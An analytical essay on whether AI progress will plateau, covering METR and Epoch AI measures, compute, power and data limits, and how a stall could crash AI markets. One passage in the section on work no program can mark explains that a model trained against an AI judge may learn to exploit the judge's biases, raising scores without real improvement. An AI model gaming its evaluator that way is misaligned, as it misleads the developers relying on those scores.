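The test is weaker evidence against a coming slowdown than it might seem, for two reasons. Six of the eight curves could only be straight or bend upwards, so the researchers were mainly testing whether progress was constant or accelerating. The flat year after GPT-4 also makes the earlier period look slow, so some of the acceleration is probably the end of that lull. The lull may also explain why the earlier analysis dated the change in the ECI to April 2024, five months before OpenAI released a reasoning model.

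Epoch AI itself also cautions that the three measures on which progress sped up focus heavily on mathematics and programming, where developers can check answers automatically and train on the results. Progress in other abilities may have sped up less, or not at all.

### METR's time horizon and the end of its public series

METR's measure has the advantage that its unit means something to people who have never seen a benchmark. As Nguyen and Fithian describe the method in their statistical critique of October 2026, METR assembled 228 software tasks, each with a program that scores the result. Software engineers attempted them against the clock, typically about four times per task, and METR averaged the times of the successful attempts. For 29% of the tasks it had too few usable timings and relied on an expert's figure instead. It then ran each model on the tasks several times and fitted this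 curve to the results:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β · log₂(t)

Here p is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person t minutes. The number α reflects the model's general ability, and β is the penalty for each doubling of the task's length. When p is 50%, the left-hand side is zero, so the time horizon is t = 2^(α/β). The calculation doesn't use release dates, so the method doesn't create the exponential growth on METR's chart.

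METR updated the chart with each important model until May 2026, when Claude Mythos became the last one on it. METR could say only that Mythos's time horizon was at least 16 hours, with a wide interval around the estimate. The longest tasks in the set take people about 30 hours, and Mythos passes so many of the tasks that few failures are left to show where its limit is. In February, the range for Claude Opus 4.6 already ran from 5 to 66 hours, according to the newsletter Understanding AI, so its upper end was more than twice the length of METR's longest task. Repeating the same tasks wouldn't help much, because each repeat adds much less information than a new task would. Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of cases a model either passed every run of a task or failed every run, compared with the roughly 60% they would expect if the runs were independent.

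Fox argues in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* that it doesn't matter whether a model's true time horizon is 12 hours or 16, because policymakers should be watching the slope. That was sensible advice while METR was still adding points. But METR stopped just before the period when people most wanted to know whether progress was slowing, so the chart can't show whether the slope has changed since then.

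It would have been a useful test of a forecast in the LessWrong post *METR time horizons now 10x year*. The post calculated that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from roughly threefold before 2024. It expected the slower pace to return in 2026 or 2027, because developers had been raising the share of compute they spent on reinforcement learning and couldn't keep doing so once that share was large. The ECI shows no sign of this slowdown yet, but the forecast also covers 2027.

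The uneven difficulty of METR's tasks distorts the minutes it reports more than the trend. When Nguyen and Fithian plotted each model's estimated ability without converting it into minutes, they got a chart almost identical to METR's. So METR's chart seems to be a decent picture of growing software ability, even where the minutes are misleading. Its axis is logarithmic, so steady doubling appears as a straight line, as does a steady rise in ECI points. One person can therefore call AI progress exponential and another can call it linear when both are describing much the same trend.

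The method works less well outside software. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's work on video understanding and a later study of a broad range of economically useful tasks. Both found only a weak link between how long a task takes people and how often AI succeeds at it. Nguyen and Fithian also see no reason why the link should hold for new software tasks longer than the current ones. If METR had month-long tasks, a model might fail them for reasons unrelated to length, or succeed surprisingly often.

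### METR's assessment of Anthropic

After its chart ended, METR tried another way of measuring the pace of AI progress. Its staff studied internal data at Anthropic and interviewed about 15 employees from 12 August to 29 October 2026. METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes its conclusions at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

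METR's best guess was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's own version of the ECI, scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It thought most of the current acceleration came from Anthropic's use of AI in its research, a share it roughly estimated at 80%, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

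METR looked for bottlenecks in algorithmic progress, training compute, compute for experiments, and data, and saw no evidence of significant ones that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. It said that its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it got more detailed information, and that it was not confident in its final view. This is still probably the best published evidence on whether a plateau will start before late 2027, since METR saw figures that other outsiders have not.

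Readers can't check much of the reasoning. Anthropic was allowed to remove anything confidential, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks. It also withheld information from METR in a few cases. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, conceded that the cuts make METR's work harder to check, but said that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* mentions that METR's own team disagreed about some of the evidence. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave it a reason to want its progress to look fast.

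METR itself considers some of the evidence weak. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal polls, Anthropic staff using the best internal model estimated they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR gave this very little weight, because people answered with little thought and because a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same factor. METR's main figure has problems too. The index favours tasks that are easy to check, and the comparison is with Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025, which may have been unusually slow.

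The acceleration is also harder to see in models the public can use. Mowshowitz accepts that someone looking only at those could see one jump, at Claude Mythos, and an otherwise unchanged pace. Adding Anthropic's newest unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

As a rough check, the record in Epoch AI's public scores rose by nearly 14 points in the 13 months from o1-mini to GPT-5 Pro, which came out in October 2025, and then by about 24 points in the 13 months to Claude Fable 5.2. This comparison exaggerates the speedup, because GPT-5 Pro was two points below the trend line and Fable 5.2 was six above it, but the scores would still be hard to interpret as a slowdown.

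### Tasks that nobody can check automatically

Two mathematical results from the last weeks of 2026 are hard to reconcile with the idea that AI had already levelled off. In November OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4, which Andreas Maier explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026). This means that multiplying two very large n-by-n grids of numbers takes about n^2.25 steps. The ordinary method takes n³, decades of human work had lowered the exponent to about 2.37, and many researchers expected the final answer to be 2. On 2 December Anthropic posted a five-page paper that settles the invariant subspace problem, the subject of *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* in Matemáticas y sus fronteras. The problem was whether every linear operator of a certain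 kind on an infinite-dimensional space maps some smaller part of that space into itself. An internal Claude model found a counterexample, so the answer is no.

These were open research problems, so the models could not have done well by remembering the answers. But proofs are among the easiest kinds of work to check, because a program can verify each line. The results are therefore strong evidence about the models' ability in mathematics, and weaker evidence about their ability to run a company or judge which research question is worth a year's work.

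In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. But if they are right about the gap, the ECI and the time horizon both overstate how fast AI is improving in general. Researchers need automatic marking to test models cheaply, and developers need it for reinforcement learning, so the abilities that are easiest to improve are also the easiest to measure, and published results overrepresent them.

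Learning from experience is one of the abilities these measures largely leave out. A new employee is usually much more useful after six months because they have learned how the workplace runs. A language model's parameters normally stay fixed after training, so it has to rely on notes and whatever else it can read during the task. Epoch AI's EBR-bench tests this kind of learning. If models did poorly on such tests for a long time while they improved quickly at mathematics and coding, that would fit the uneven version of a stall in the OECD scenarios.

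Revenue is a crude measure of usefulness that doesn't depend on automatic marking. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) adds up the revenue of the frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini. The total grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Growth sped up partly because Anthropic, which had been growing about tenfold a year compared with three- to fourfold for OpenAI, came to make up a larger share of the total. Revenue can also grow for years after a technology stops improving, as more people adopt it. The growth suggests that progress isn't confined to tests, but it doesn't rule out a plateau in open-ended work.

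### What the start of a plateau would look like

A plateau would first appear as a lack of new records, but gaps between records are normal. In Epoch AI's data up to September 2026, the longest gap between records set by reasoning models was 104 days, from o1 to Gemini 2.5 Pro. The gap after GPT-4 was nearly a year. A few months without a record, or one disappointing release, would therefore be very weak evidence of a plateau.

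Epoch AI's trend line gives a rough idea of how long it would take to detect a stall. At its present slope, the line reaches 174 around April 2027, and the bottom of its 90% range reaches 174 around August. So if progress had stopped in November 2026 and no model beat 174, the ECI would take about nine months to show anything unusual. The year after GPT-4 is a reason to wait even longer. Investors are unlikely to wait that long, and could sell because of a plateau that turns out to be temporary.

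The number of companies that are stuck matters as much as how long the record stands. In 2023 the record did not move, but every company except the record holder was catching up. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each released new models that barely beat their own previous ones, one company's delays could not explain it. The flattening would also have to appear on tests where scores can still rise substantially, since scores on a nearly solved test level off even if models keep improving. A plateau would mean gains of only a point or two a year for at least two years. Gains of 6 points a year, the earlier pace of models without reasoning, would be a real slowdown but not a plateau.

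We would then need to know whether developers were still trying as hard. If training compute had kept growing and scores had not, the methods would be reaching their limits, as the forecast's first step requires. If spending had fallen first, the cause would be money. Developers might also hold back on purpose. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a voluntary slowdown in improving frontier models, and The Indian Express lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI among the supporters. If these companies did slow down, public scores could stop rising while the methods could still produce large improvements, and only people with access to the companies' internal results could tell the difference.

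## What could stop progress: limits on compute, data and training

A chart of scores that ends in 2026 can't show a plateau in 2028, so anyone who forecasts one needs to identify a cause. The usual proposals are that bigger training runs will stop producing worthwhile gains, that chips, electricity or text will run short, that reinforcement learning will get too expensive, or that present models lack some ability that more training won't give them. These are all real difficulties, but most seem more likely to slow progress than to stop it.

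### Diminishing returns

A scaling law relates a model's error in predicting text to the compute that went into training it:

error = E + A / C^a

Here C is training compute, A is a constant, and a sets how quickly extra compute reduces the error. E is the error that would remain with unlimited compute, because text is partly unpredictable. The exponent a is small, so each further reduction in error of the same size takes more compute than the last.

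Early estimates for language models put a close to 0.05. With a = 0.05, E set to zero and the present error scaled to 100, reducing the error to 90 takes (100/90)^20, or about 8, times as much compute. The table gives the same calculation for larger reductions. Its last column assumes that training compute keeps growing fivefold a year.

| Error | Compute relative to today | Increase for this step | Time for this step |
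|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 8 times | 8 times | 16 months |
| 80 | 87 times | 11 times | 18 months |
| 70 | 1,250 times | 14 times | 20 months |
| 60 | 27,000 times | 22 times | 23 months |

If a training run costs $500 million today, the run that reached 70 would cost more than $600 billion at today's prices. A plateau still isn't inevitable, because chips get cheaper and methods get more efficient. As long as compute grows fivefold a year, each step takes only two or three months longer than the one before. If compute grew only 2.5-fold a year, the same steps would take between 2.3 and 3.4 years each.

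A scaling law could also fail, or it could hold while the abilities people care about stop improving. *AI in 2030*, an Epoch AI report commissioned by Google DeepMind, found little public evidence of either. For each tenfold increase in training compute, scores had been rising about 14% on GPQA, a multiple-choice test of doctoral-level science, and 19% on a set of hard mathematics problems. Even the disappointing GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o by about 20% and 26% on the same two tests, roughly as expected from its size. Still, training compute accounts for less than half of the variation between models' GPQA scores, so a lot depends on how developers use it.

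### Chips and the time it takes to build

Epoch AI also concluded that training compute could keep growing at its usual pace until 2030. The largest training run would then use about 10^29 arithmetic operations, a thousand times more than the largest models of 2025 used. The biggest computing cluster of 2020 would have needed over 3,000 years to complete that run. The hardware would cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

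The report names three likely causes of a break in the trend. Investors or governments could change their minds, chips or power could run short, or AI could take over much of AI research. The last would speed up progress.

A separate analysis by Epoch AI, from about the same time, is gloomier. It starts from the fact that investors don't know what a much larger model will be worth. They are therefore unlikely to pay for a thousandfold increase in compute all at once. They would rather pay for a tenfold increase, see how the product sells, and then decide about the next. When compute was cheap they could find out quickly, but each larger step involves something slower to build:

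| What has to happen | Investment in compute | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or a power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

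The analysis's best guess is that each tenfold increase adds about a year between the decision to build and the finished model, though at one point it uses eight months. OpenAI's compute, worth over $15 billion at the time, was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that pace, it would have reached a trillion dollars' worth around 2030, but the longer waits push this back to about 2035.

Epoch AI points out two weaknesses in the argument. Companies can sometimes build much faster, as xAI did when it finished its Colossus data centre in 122 days. Investors also may not wait for sales figures before paying for the next step, and so far they haven't. Construction does still take time. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a page of running estimates, says a gigawatt data centre now takes about two years to build. But in November 2026 Epoch AI's *Our latest work* put the growth in compute spending at fourfold a year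 for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI, faster than the 2.2-fold growth in the original argument.

The size of the whole industry sets a harder limit. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. The two companies have grown faster than the industry by taking a larger share of its compute. If they started at 20% and quadrupled their compute every year while the world total tripled, they would have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. From then on they could grow only as fast as chip production.

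To keep up fourfold growth at that point, the world would have to more than double its capital spending on AI every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI has begun to speed up the whole economy dramatically. It therefore expects frontier compute to grow more slowly within a few years, but sees "no reason to expect a progress 'wall'", because companies would still be adding more chips and better ones.

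Two smaller sources of growth are also running out. Since 2020 developers have made training runs about 1.4 times longer each year, but a run of more than about nine months makes little economic sense, because a rival can start later with better chips and methods and still finish first. Epoch AI expects runs to reach that limit around 2027. If nothing replaces this source of growth, annual growth in training compute would then drop from fivefold to about 3.6-fold. The other source is using fewer bits for each number, which makes chips about twice as fast each time the number of bits is halved. Over the past decade AI developers have gone from 32 bits to 8 or 4. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* says there is little or no room to go lower.

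Chips are already scarce. Epoch AI found that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips used only about 12% of the world's advanced processor output, but over 90% of its high-bandwidth memory (the fast memory that sits beside the processor) and of the factory capacity for joining the two. The memory shortage has since got worse. *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad* (Herbst, 2026) reports a Taiwanese manufacturer's view that supply won't match demand before late 2028. The head of Micron, one of the three main producers, expects supply to be "much tighter in calendar 2027 and 2028", according to Engadget's *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem*. SK Hynix, another of the three, expects the shortage to last until 2030, according to Root.cz's *Nedostatek pamětí může trvat až do roku 2030, říká výrobce SK Hynix*.

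These companies profit from high memory prices, so they have an incentive to talk about scarcity. Howell (2026), in *Beyond the Memory Cycle*, raises the opposite risk, that they will build too many factories and create a glut. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is still growing 2.5-fold a year, down from about sixfold in 2023.

### Electricity

The figures on power look worse than those on chips. According to *A 'mismatch in timing'* (Arshad, 2026), data centres' demand for electricity is growing 19% a year, while the American grid is growing only 2%. Utilities don't usually connect customers they can't serve, so data centres will probably have to queue. They may have to wait years for full service, or accept a supply that the utility can interrupt when the grid is under strain (Fortune, 2026).

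A low success rate for developers' requests to connect to the grid is poor evidence of a power shortage. Developers have asked for 1,066 gigawatts of connections in the United States, about 83% of the capacity of all the country's large power plants, and the consultancy Wood Mackenzie expects utilities to commit to about 28% of it. TechRadar's *'How do you know what's real?'* explains that many developers file the same project with several utilities, and that some applicants are speculators with no customer. When one utility group, Exelon, began asking for financial commitments, its list of likely projects shrank by nearly 40%.

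Real projects do run into trouble. The Week's *Data centers* describes shortages of workers and gas turbines, and a data centre in New Mexico that Oracle may have to delay or cancel because state regulators blocked its gas pipeline. Many companies are trying to avoid the grid by building their own gas plants, though IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* notes that a lot of these are at an early stage. (The IEA is the International Energy Agency.)

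Yet the large AI sites that the agency tracks by satellite grew from under 2 gigawatts to 17 in two years, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*. This is probably partly because electricity is a small part of a site's cost. Amazon's 1.1-gigawatt site for Anthropic cost about $35 billion, by Epoch AI's estimate, and a company with that much equipment waiting can afford to pay well over the normal price for power. Grid delays could hold back particular companies for a year or two, but they seem less likely to hold back the whole industry for much longer than that. METR's staff, who saw Anthropic's internal figures, expected no serious bottleneck within 12 months.

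### Running out of text

Developers measure text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *AI in 2030* estimates the stock of public text written by people at between 100 trillion and 1,000 trillion tokens. Training sets have been growing 2.7-fold a year, and at that rate they would soon use up that stock. Epoch AI says in one passage that this could happen before 2027 and in another that it could happen before 2030.

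Developers have two ways around this. They can train on images, audio and video, which might increase the stock of data tenfold, enough to last until about 2030, but another million hours of video may not improve the abilities that customers pay for. They can also train on synthetic data, which is text that models write. In early 2024 OpenAI's models were already producing about 100 billion tokens a day, or over 36 trillion a year.

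Training a model on its own writing is largely circular without some outside check, since the model can only repeat what it has already learned. An automatic check makes it work better, because training on the rare attempt that passes teaches the model to do reliably what it used to do by luck. This method also needs relatively little human data. For the reasoning model R1, the Chinese company DeepSeek used human problems amounting to perhaps tens of millions of tokens, from which the model generated trillions.

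The text shortage is probably real. But if the earlier of the two dates was right, developers have already used nearly all the public text, and the best models still improved quickly in the second half of 2026.

### How badly reinforcement learning scales

Relying on synthetic data makes progress depend more on reinforcement learning, which may not be able to sustain it. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argued in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (October 2025) that the gains from this kind of training had taken little compute only because developers had started from almost none.

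Ord's main evidence is a pair of charts that OpenAI published with o1, showing the model's scores on a mathematics competition. Giving the model 100 times more compute to answer questions raised its score from about 20% to 80%. Using 100 times more compute for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%, so the line on that chart is about half as steep. Going from 20% to 80% through reinforcement learning would take 10,000 times more compute. OpenAI's later results for o3 and GPT-5 roughly fitted the same pattern.

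Ord compares this with pre-training, where each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times more compute. Other researchers have estimated that 1,000 times more inference compute gives about the same benefit as one of these steps. If reinforcement learning needs twice as many tenfold increases as inference for the same benefit, it would need 1,000,000 times more compute to match one step.

Part of the reason is that a model learns little from each attempt in reinforcement learning. It may write thousands of tokens and then get feedback only on whether the final answer was right, whereas in pre-training it gets a correction after every token.

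This mattered little at first, because when reinforcement learning used 1% as much compute as pre-training, a tenfold increase in it raised total training compute by only about 9%. Once the two are equal, as xAI's chart suggested they were for Grok 4 in July 2025, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning makes the total 5.5 times as large. Ord thought there might be one more jump beyond GPT-5 before scaling up reinforcement learning became too expensive. After that, most gains would have to come from longer reasoning, which raises the cost of each use of the model.

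The fullest reply is Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026). It accepts that reinforcement learning helps largely by making longer reasoning useful. But it calls the evidence for the 10,000-fold figure thin, because the charts have few points and OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axis. It also cites a much smaller-scale experiment in which a better training algorithm more than doubled the slope.

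According to the same reply, reasoning doesn't stay expensive. In April 2025 OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to solve 27% of the problems on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test. In December GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Each token cost more, but the whole job cost about a third as much. Epoch AI estimates that costs generally fall by a factor of very roughly five to ten each year, so a task that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it might cost $500 two years later. Costs may actually fall more slowly, because small, cheap models tend to do better on tests than in use.

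As of 2026, Ord's argument has done badly as a forecast of slower progress. The ECI record has risen since GPT-5 more than one would expect if the main way of improving models were running out. Some of that rise could be the last cheap jump that Ord allowed for. However, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not behind Anthropic's acceleration, which suggests that better methods supplied much of it, and Ord's calculations assume fixed methods. Ord may well have been right about how o1 and o3 scaled. Outsiders can't settle the matter, because companies don't publish how much reinforcement learning they now do or how much it improves their models.

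### Work that no program can mark

Reinforcement learning needs a way to judge which attempts to reward. A set of tests can check a thousand attempts at a programming problem in minutes for almost nothing. But a person might need an hour to judge each attempt at a business plan, and two competent people might disagree. The only real test is to run the business for a year, which gives a single result that depends heavily on luck and doesn't show which part of the plan was wrong.

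Developers use another model as the judge, but the model being trained may learn to match the judge's biases. If the judge slightly prefers long, confident answers, thousands of rounds of training will make the answers longer and more confident, and the scores will go up while the plans get no better. Breaking a job into parts that a program can check helps with some work, but a plan can pass every check on its parts and still be bad.

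Results from late 2026 suggest that the problem remains. Epoch AI tested six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its staff's work. In November it reported that none met the standard it expects of an employee, even though those two models top its index. Tasks from one small organisation can't show how large the gap is elsewhere, or whether it is closing. But if only part of AI plateaus, open-ended work is the most likely part.

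### Learning on the job

Some sceptics think a more fundamental problem than marking is that models can't learn from experience once their parameters are fixed. Continuing to train a model on each day's work is difficult because training usually needs many examples of a lesson that a person would pick up from one. It also tends to damage skills the model already has, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. These sceptics think the missing ability, called continual learning, needs a new paradigm and can't be added to present models. Until somebody finds one, they expect AI to remain very capable but unable to retain what it learns from one day to the next.

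The argument that notes may be enough is only partly convincing. Developers can use reinforcement learning to make models better at keeping and using notes, and can put lessons from many users into the next model a few months later. But *AI in 2030* lists as a weakness that models struggle to use long documents on hard problems, though they read them quickly, and a model that can't make good use of its notes won't learn much from them.

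A better reply is that earlier gaps have closed. The same report gives "autonomously prove a new substantive mathematical theorem" as an example of a task on which larger models had shown little improvement. By the end of 2026 AI had found the exponent of matrix multiplication. Similarly, letting models reason for longer was an inefficient way to improve them until they were good enough for reinforcement learning to work on them. So if models lack an ability now, even one that scaling hasn't helped with yet, that is fairly weak evidence that they will still lack it in three years.

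The sceptics' argument also has a gap, because models have improved quickly without ever being able to learn on the job. This inability may limit how much of a person's work AI can take over, which matters a great deal to investors. But it would cause a plateau only if developers had used up most of the other ways to improve models.

### Slower progress or none

A rough calculation helps separate limits that would slow progress from those that would halt it. It assumes that effective compute initially grows 15-fold a year and that ECI scores rise in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute. The table shows what happens when growth in each component of that compute slows. The third column uses the pace of reasoning models, and the fourth that of non-reasoning models.

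| Yearly growth in training compute | Yearly gain in algorithms | ECI points a year, recent pace | ECI points a year, older pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 3 times | 14 | 6 |
| 2.5 times | 3 times | 10 | 4.5 |
| none | 3 times | 6 | 2.5 |
| none | 1.5 times | 2 | 1 |

Shortages of memory, queues for grid connections and the end of spare capacity would all slow the growth of training compute towards that of chip production (the second row). Progress would slow noticeably but would be far from a plateau. Even if training compute stopped growing, scores would still rise by about 6 points a year at the recent pace. For that to fall to a point or two, better methods would also have to stop appearing, or the extra gains that came with reasoning models would have to disappear.

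Those two things could happen together. Researchers need compute to test new methods, so a freeze in compute would probably slow algorithmic progress too. But it would take something drastic to cause a freeze, such as investors withdrawing, governments forbidding larger training runs, or a war cutting off Taiwan, where a single company, TSMC, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. Even then, the full effect would take time, because developers already own millions of chips, and Epoch AI found that they typically keep using leading chips to train frontier models for nearly four years after the chips' release.

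## How a plateau could turn into a market crash

A plateau wouldn't immediately change AI companies' products or customers, but their shares could still lose much of their value because investors have paid for better products that don't exist yet. Several things would have to happen before a plateau caused a crash, and some are less certain than people who predict an AI crash tend to assume.

### From stalled models to cancelled orders

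Prices would probably fall first. The developer of the best model can charge extra for it only until rivals catch up. The cost of having AI do a given task already falls steeply every year, and developers make up for this by releasing better models, for which customers will again pay full price. In a plateau, they would have nothing better to release. Within a year or so, several companies would probably be selling very similar models, and others would be giving away similar models that anyone can download and run. If the price of using the best models then fell to a fifth in a year, customers would have to use them five times as much to keep revenue level.

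That could happen, because cheap AI suits many jobs that expensive AI doesn't. But investors have been paying share prices that assume revenue will multiply every year. Even if revenue held steady, they would cut their forecasts and share prices would fall.

Orders for chips could fall much further than revenue, because they depend on how fast demand for computing is growing, not on how high it is. Suppose a cloud company, which rents out computing, owns a million chips and buys a million more this year because demand is doubling. If demand then stays at its new level, the company only has to replace chips as they wear out. If chips last five years, it replaces 400,000 of its two million each year, so its orders drop by 60% even though customers are using as much AI as before. Orders would fall even further in the first year, because half of the chips would be nearly new.

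Chipmakers can't adjust that fast. ServerNews' *$100-млрд мегасделка NVIDIA и OpenAI дальше громких заявлений* describes a late-2025 filing in which Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, set out the risk. Nvidia has to order components more than a year ahead, often under prepaid contracts it can't cancel. If its customers cut back, it could be left with unsold stock and penalties.

Debt spreads the damage to lenders. If a company builds a $10 billion data centre with $8 billion of borrowed money, and a drop in rents for computing cuts the site's value to $7.5 billion, the shareholders lose their entire $2 billion and the lenders stand to lose $500 million. Lenders who expect this charge higher interest or stop lending to builders, and those builders cancel orders too. The fall in share prices has then led to a fall in investment, which the scenario also requires.

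Several of the steps from a plateau to a crash might not happen. Customers on long contracts might keep paying the old prices. A rich cloud company might keep building through a plateau because it expects the plateau to end and doesn't want to be short of capacity when it does. If enough companies did that, orders would hold up and the lenders would stay solvent.

### Why a small change in expected growth moves prices so much

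The simplest formula for valuing a share is

price = payout / (r − g)

The payout is what the company will pay on each share next year, r is the yearly return that investors require, and g is how fast they expect the payout to grow each year, forever. The table applies the formula to a share that will pay $3 next year.

| Required return (r) | Expected growth (g) | Price |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7% | $100 |
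| 10% | 4% | $50 |
| 11% | 7% | $75 |
| 11% | 4% | $43 |

Cutting expected growth from 7% to 4% halves the price, even if present earnings don't fall. Higher interest rates also lower it. When safe government bonds pay more, investors want a higher return from shares, and a one-point rise in r cuts this share's price by a quarter even if nobody has changed their mind about AI. The same rise cuts the price of a company growing only 2% a year by 11%. So AI shares should fall further than others when rates go up, and a steep fall in them isn't by itself a sign that investors have lost faith in the technology.

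No company can grow 7% a year forever, since it would eventually outgrow the economy. A more realistic plateau would cut short a period of fast growth. Suppose investors expect a company's payouts to grow 30% a year for ten years and 4% a year after that. At a required return of 10%, a share is worth about 92 times next year's payout, and more than three quarters of that value comes from payouts after the tenth year. If the fast growth lasts only five years, the share is worth about 37 times next year's payout, or 60% less. Payouts over the first five years are the same in both cases, so shareholders could lose more than half their money years before the company earned less than expected.

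### The money at stake

In May 2026 Morgan Stanley expected the five largest builders of AI data centres to spend more than $800 billion on capital investment in 2026 and $1.1 trillion in 2027. According to Hindustan Times' *AI Is Distorting Practically Everything About the Economy*, the 2027 figure would be 3.3% of US GDP, more than projected spending on national defence. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), the economist Jason Furman instead counts spending on all American data centres and the computers and communications equipment in them. He puts it at about $840 billion a year, already a larger share of the economy than the telecom boom reached in the late 1990s.

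How dangerous this is for a company depends on its operating cash flow, the cash its ordinary business brings in. A company that spends less than this on data centres can pay for them itself, and if they turn out to be a mistake, its shareholders have wasted some money. If it spends more, it has to borrow or sell shares, so it depends on what lenders and investors think of AI at the time. CNN's *Wall Street sell-off wipes out Nasdaq’s gains for the year* reported that by November 2026 the companies building data centres were raising debt and selling shares as well as using their own cash.

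The companies most exposed are the "neoclouds", smaller firms such as CoreWeave that borrow heavily to buy AI chips and rent them out. On 5 November the cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt against default for five years reached a record, according to The Korea Times' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026). Nvidia is among the least exposed. *Nvidia-Aktie* (2026), an article on a German investors' site, reports that the company made a net profit of $65.3 billion on revenue of $115.8 billion in the latest quarter.

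But Nvidia has tied itself to weaker companies by helping them pay for its chips. It owns shares in CoreWeave and Anthropic, and it lends large sums to AI companies that buy its chips, as NHPR's *The AI boom had a really bad week* explains. In 2025 it announced a plan to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as OpenAI installed at least 10 gigawatts of its chips. Analysts thought the deal could bring Nvidia as much as $500 billion in revenue. In December 2025, ServerNews reported that the two companies still hadn't signed a final agreement.

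Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in a developer, which spends it all on the chipmaker's chips. At Nvidia's gross margin of about 75%, those chips cost $2.5 billion to make. The chipmaker reports $10 billion in sales and owns a stake it values at $10 billion, for a net outlay of $2.5 billion. This is a very good deal while the developer does well, and the chipmaker would lose fairly little cash even if the stake became worthless. But the sales look like outside demand even though the chipmaker funded them. If the developer fails, the chipmaker loses both the stake and the future orders it expected, and its other shareholders discover how much of its growth depended on its own money.

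The boom has added less to American GDP than its size suggests. Furman used the Federal Reserve's main economic model and found that the buildout alone had raised GDP by about 0.3% by the third quarter of 2026. Spending on data centres was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend, but about three quarters of the extra went on imported equipment, and imports don't add to GDP. Rising share prices added roughly as much again, because people spend more when they feel richer, for a total of about 0.6%. Ernie Tedeschi, chief economist at the payments company Stripe, found a similar gap for the first quarter, when computer spending appeared to supply 1.7 points of the economy's 2% growth rate but only 0.4 points after subtracting imports.

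In Furman's simulation, an end to the data-centre boom and the loss of the gains in AI shares would reduce growth by about half a percentage point in the following year and a quarter of a point in the year after. That would be unpleasant but far from a recession. If so, a crash in AI need not make itself worse by ruining AI companies' customers.

The estimate may be too mild because it roughly reverses the effects of the boom, and a bust can also bring bankruptcies and banks that suddenly refuse to lend. Furman warns that this is one model and not definitive. A lot of household wealth also depends on a few share prices, since seven companies account for about two fifths of the rise in the value of American public companies since OpenAI launched ChatGPT.

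### Why AI developers might suffer less than their suppliers

Some people who expect a plateau don't think it would ruin the developers, because it would save them a lot of money. Once bigger training runs stop producing better models, a developer can stop paying for them almost at once. Its existing model could then earn money for years instead of going out of date within months.

Chips would probably stay in use longer too, because part of the pressure to replace them comes from the race to train the next model. Buying $300 billion of chips works out to $100 billion a year if they last three years, but only $50 billion a year if they last six. ServerNews reports that Michael Burry, an investor known for betting on falling prices, accuses Nvidia and other chipmakers of overstating how long their chips last, and that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, replied that six-year-old chips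 were still running at full capacity. A plateau would strengthen Huang's case, at least until newer chips used so much less electricity that the old ones weren't worth running.

Cloud companies would be in a much worse position. They have already paid for the buildings and need years of rent to recover the money. When a developer cancels a training run, the cloud company is left with idle chips. If many developers cancel at once, the price of renting computing power drops, which lowers the developers' costs further.

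The argument is right about who would lose most, but it overstates how much developers would gain. Every developer would make the same savings. With several selling equally good models and none spending much on training, competition would push prices down towards the cost of running the models, and customers would get most of the benefit. Developers that don't yet cover their costs would also still need investors, and a plateau would make it harder to raise money. OpenAI was trying to raise $20 billion in early December 2026, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI misses revenue target, triggering global AI stock selloff*.

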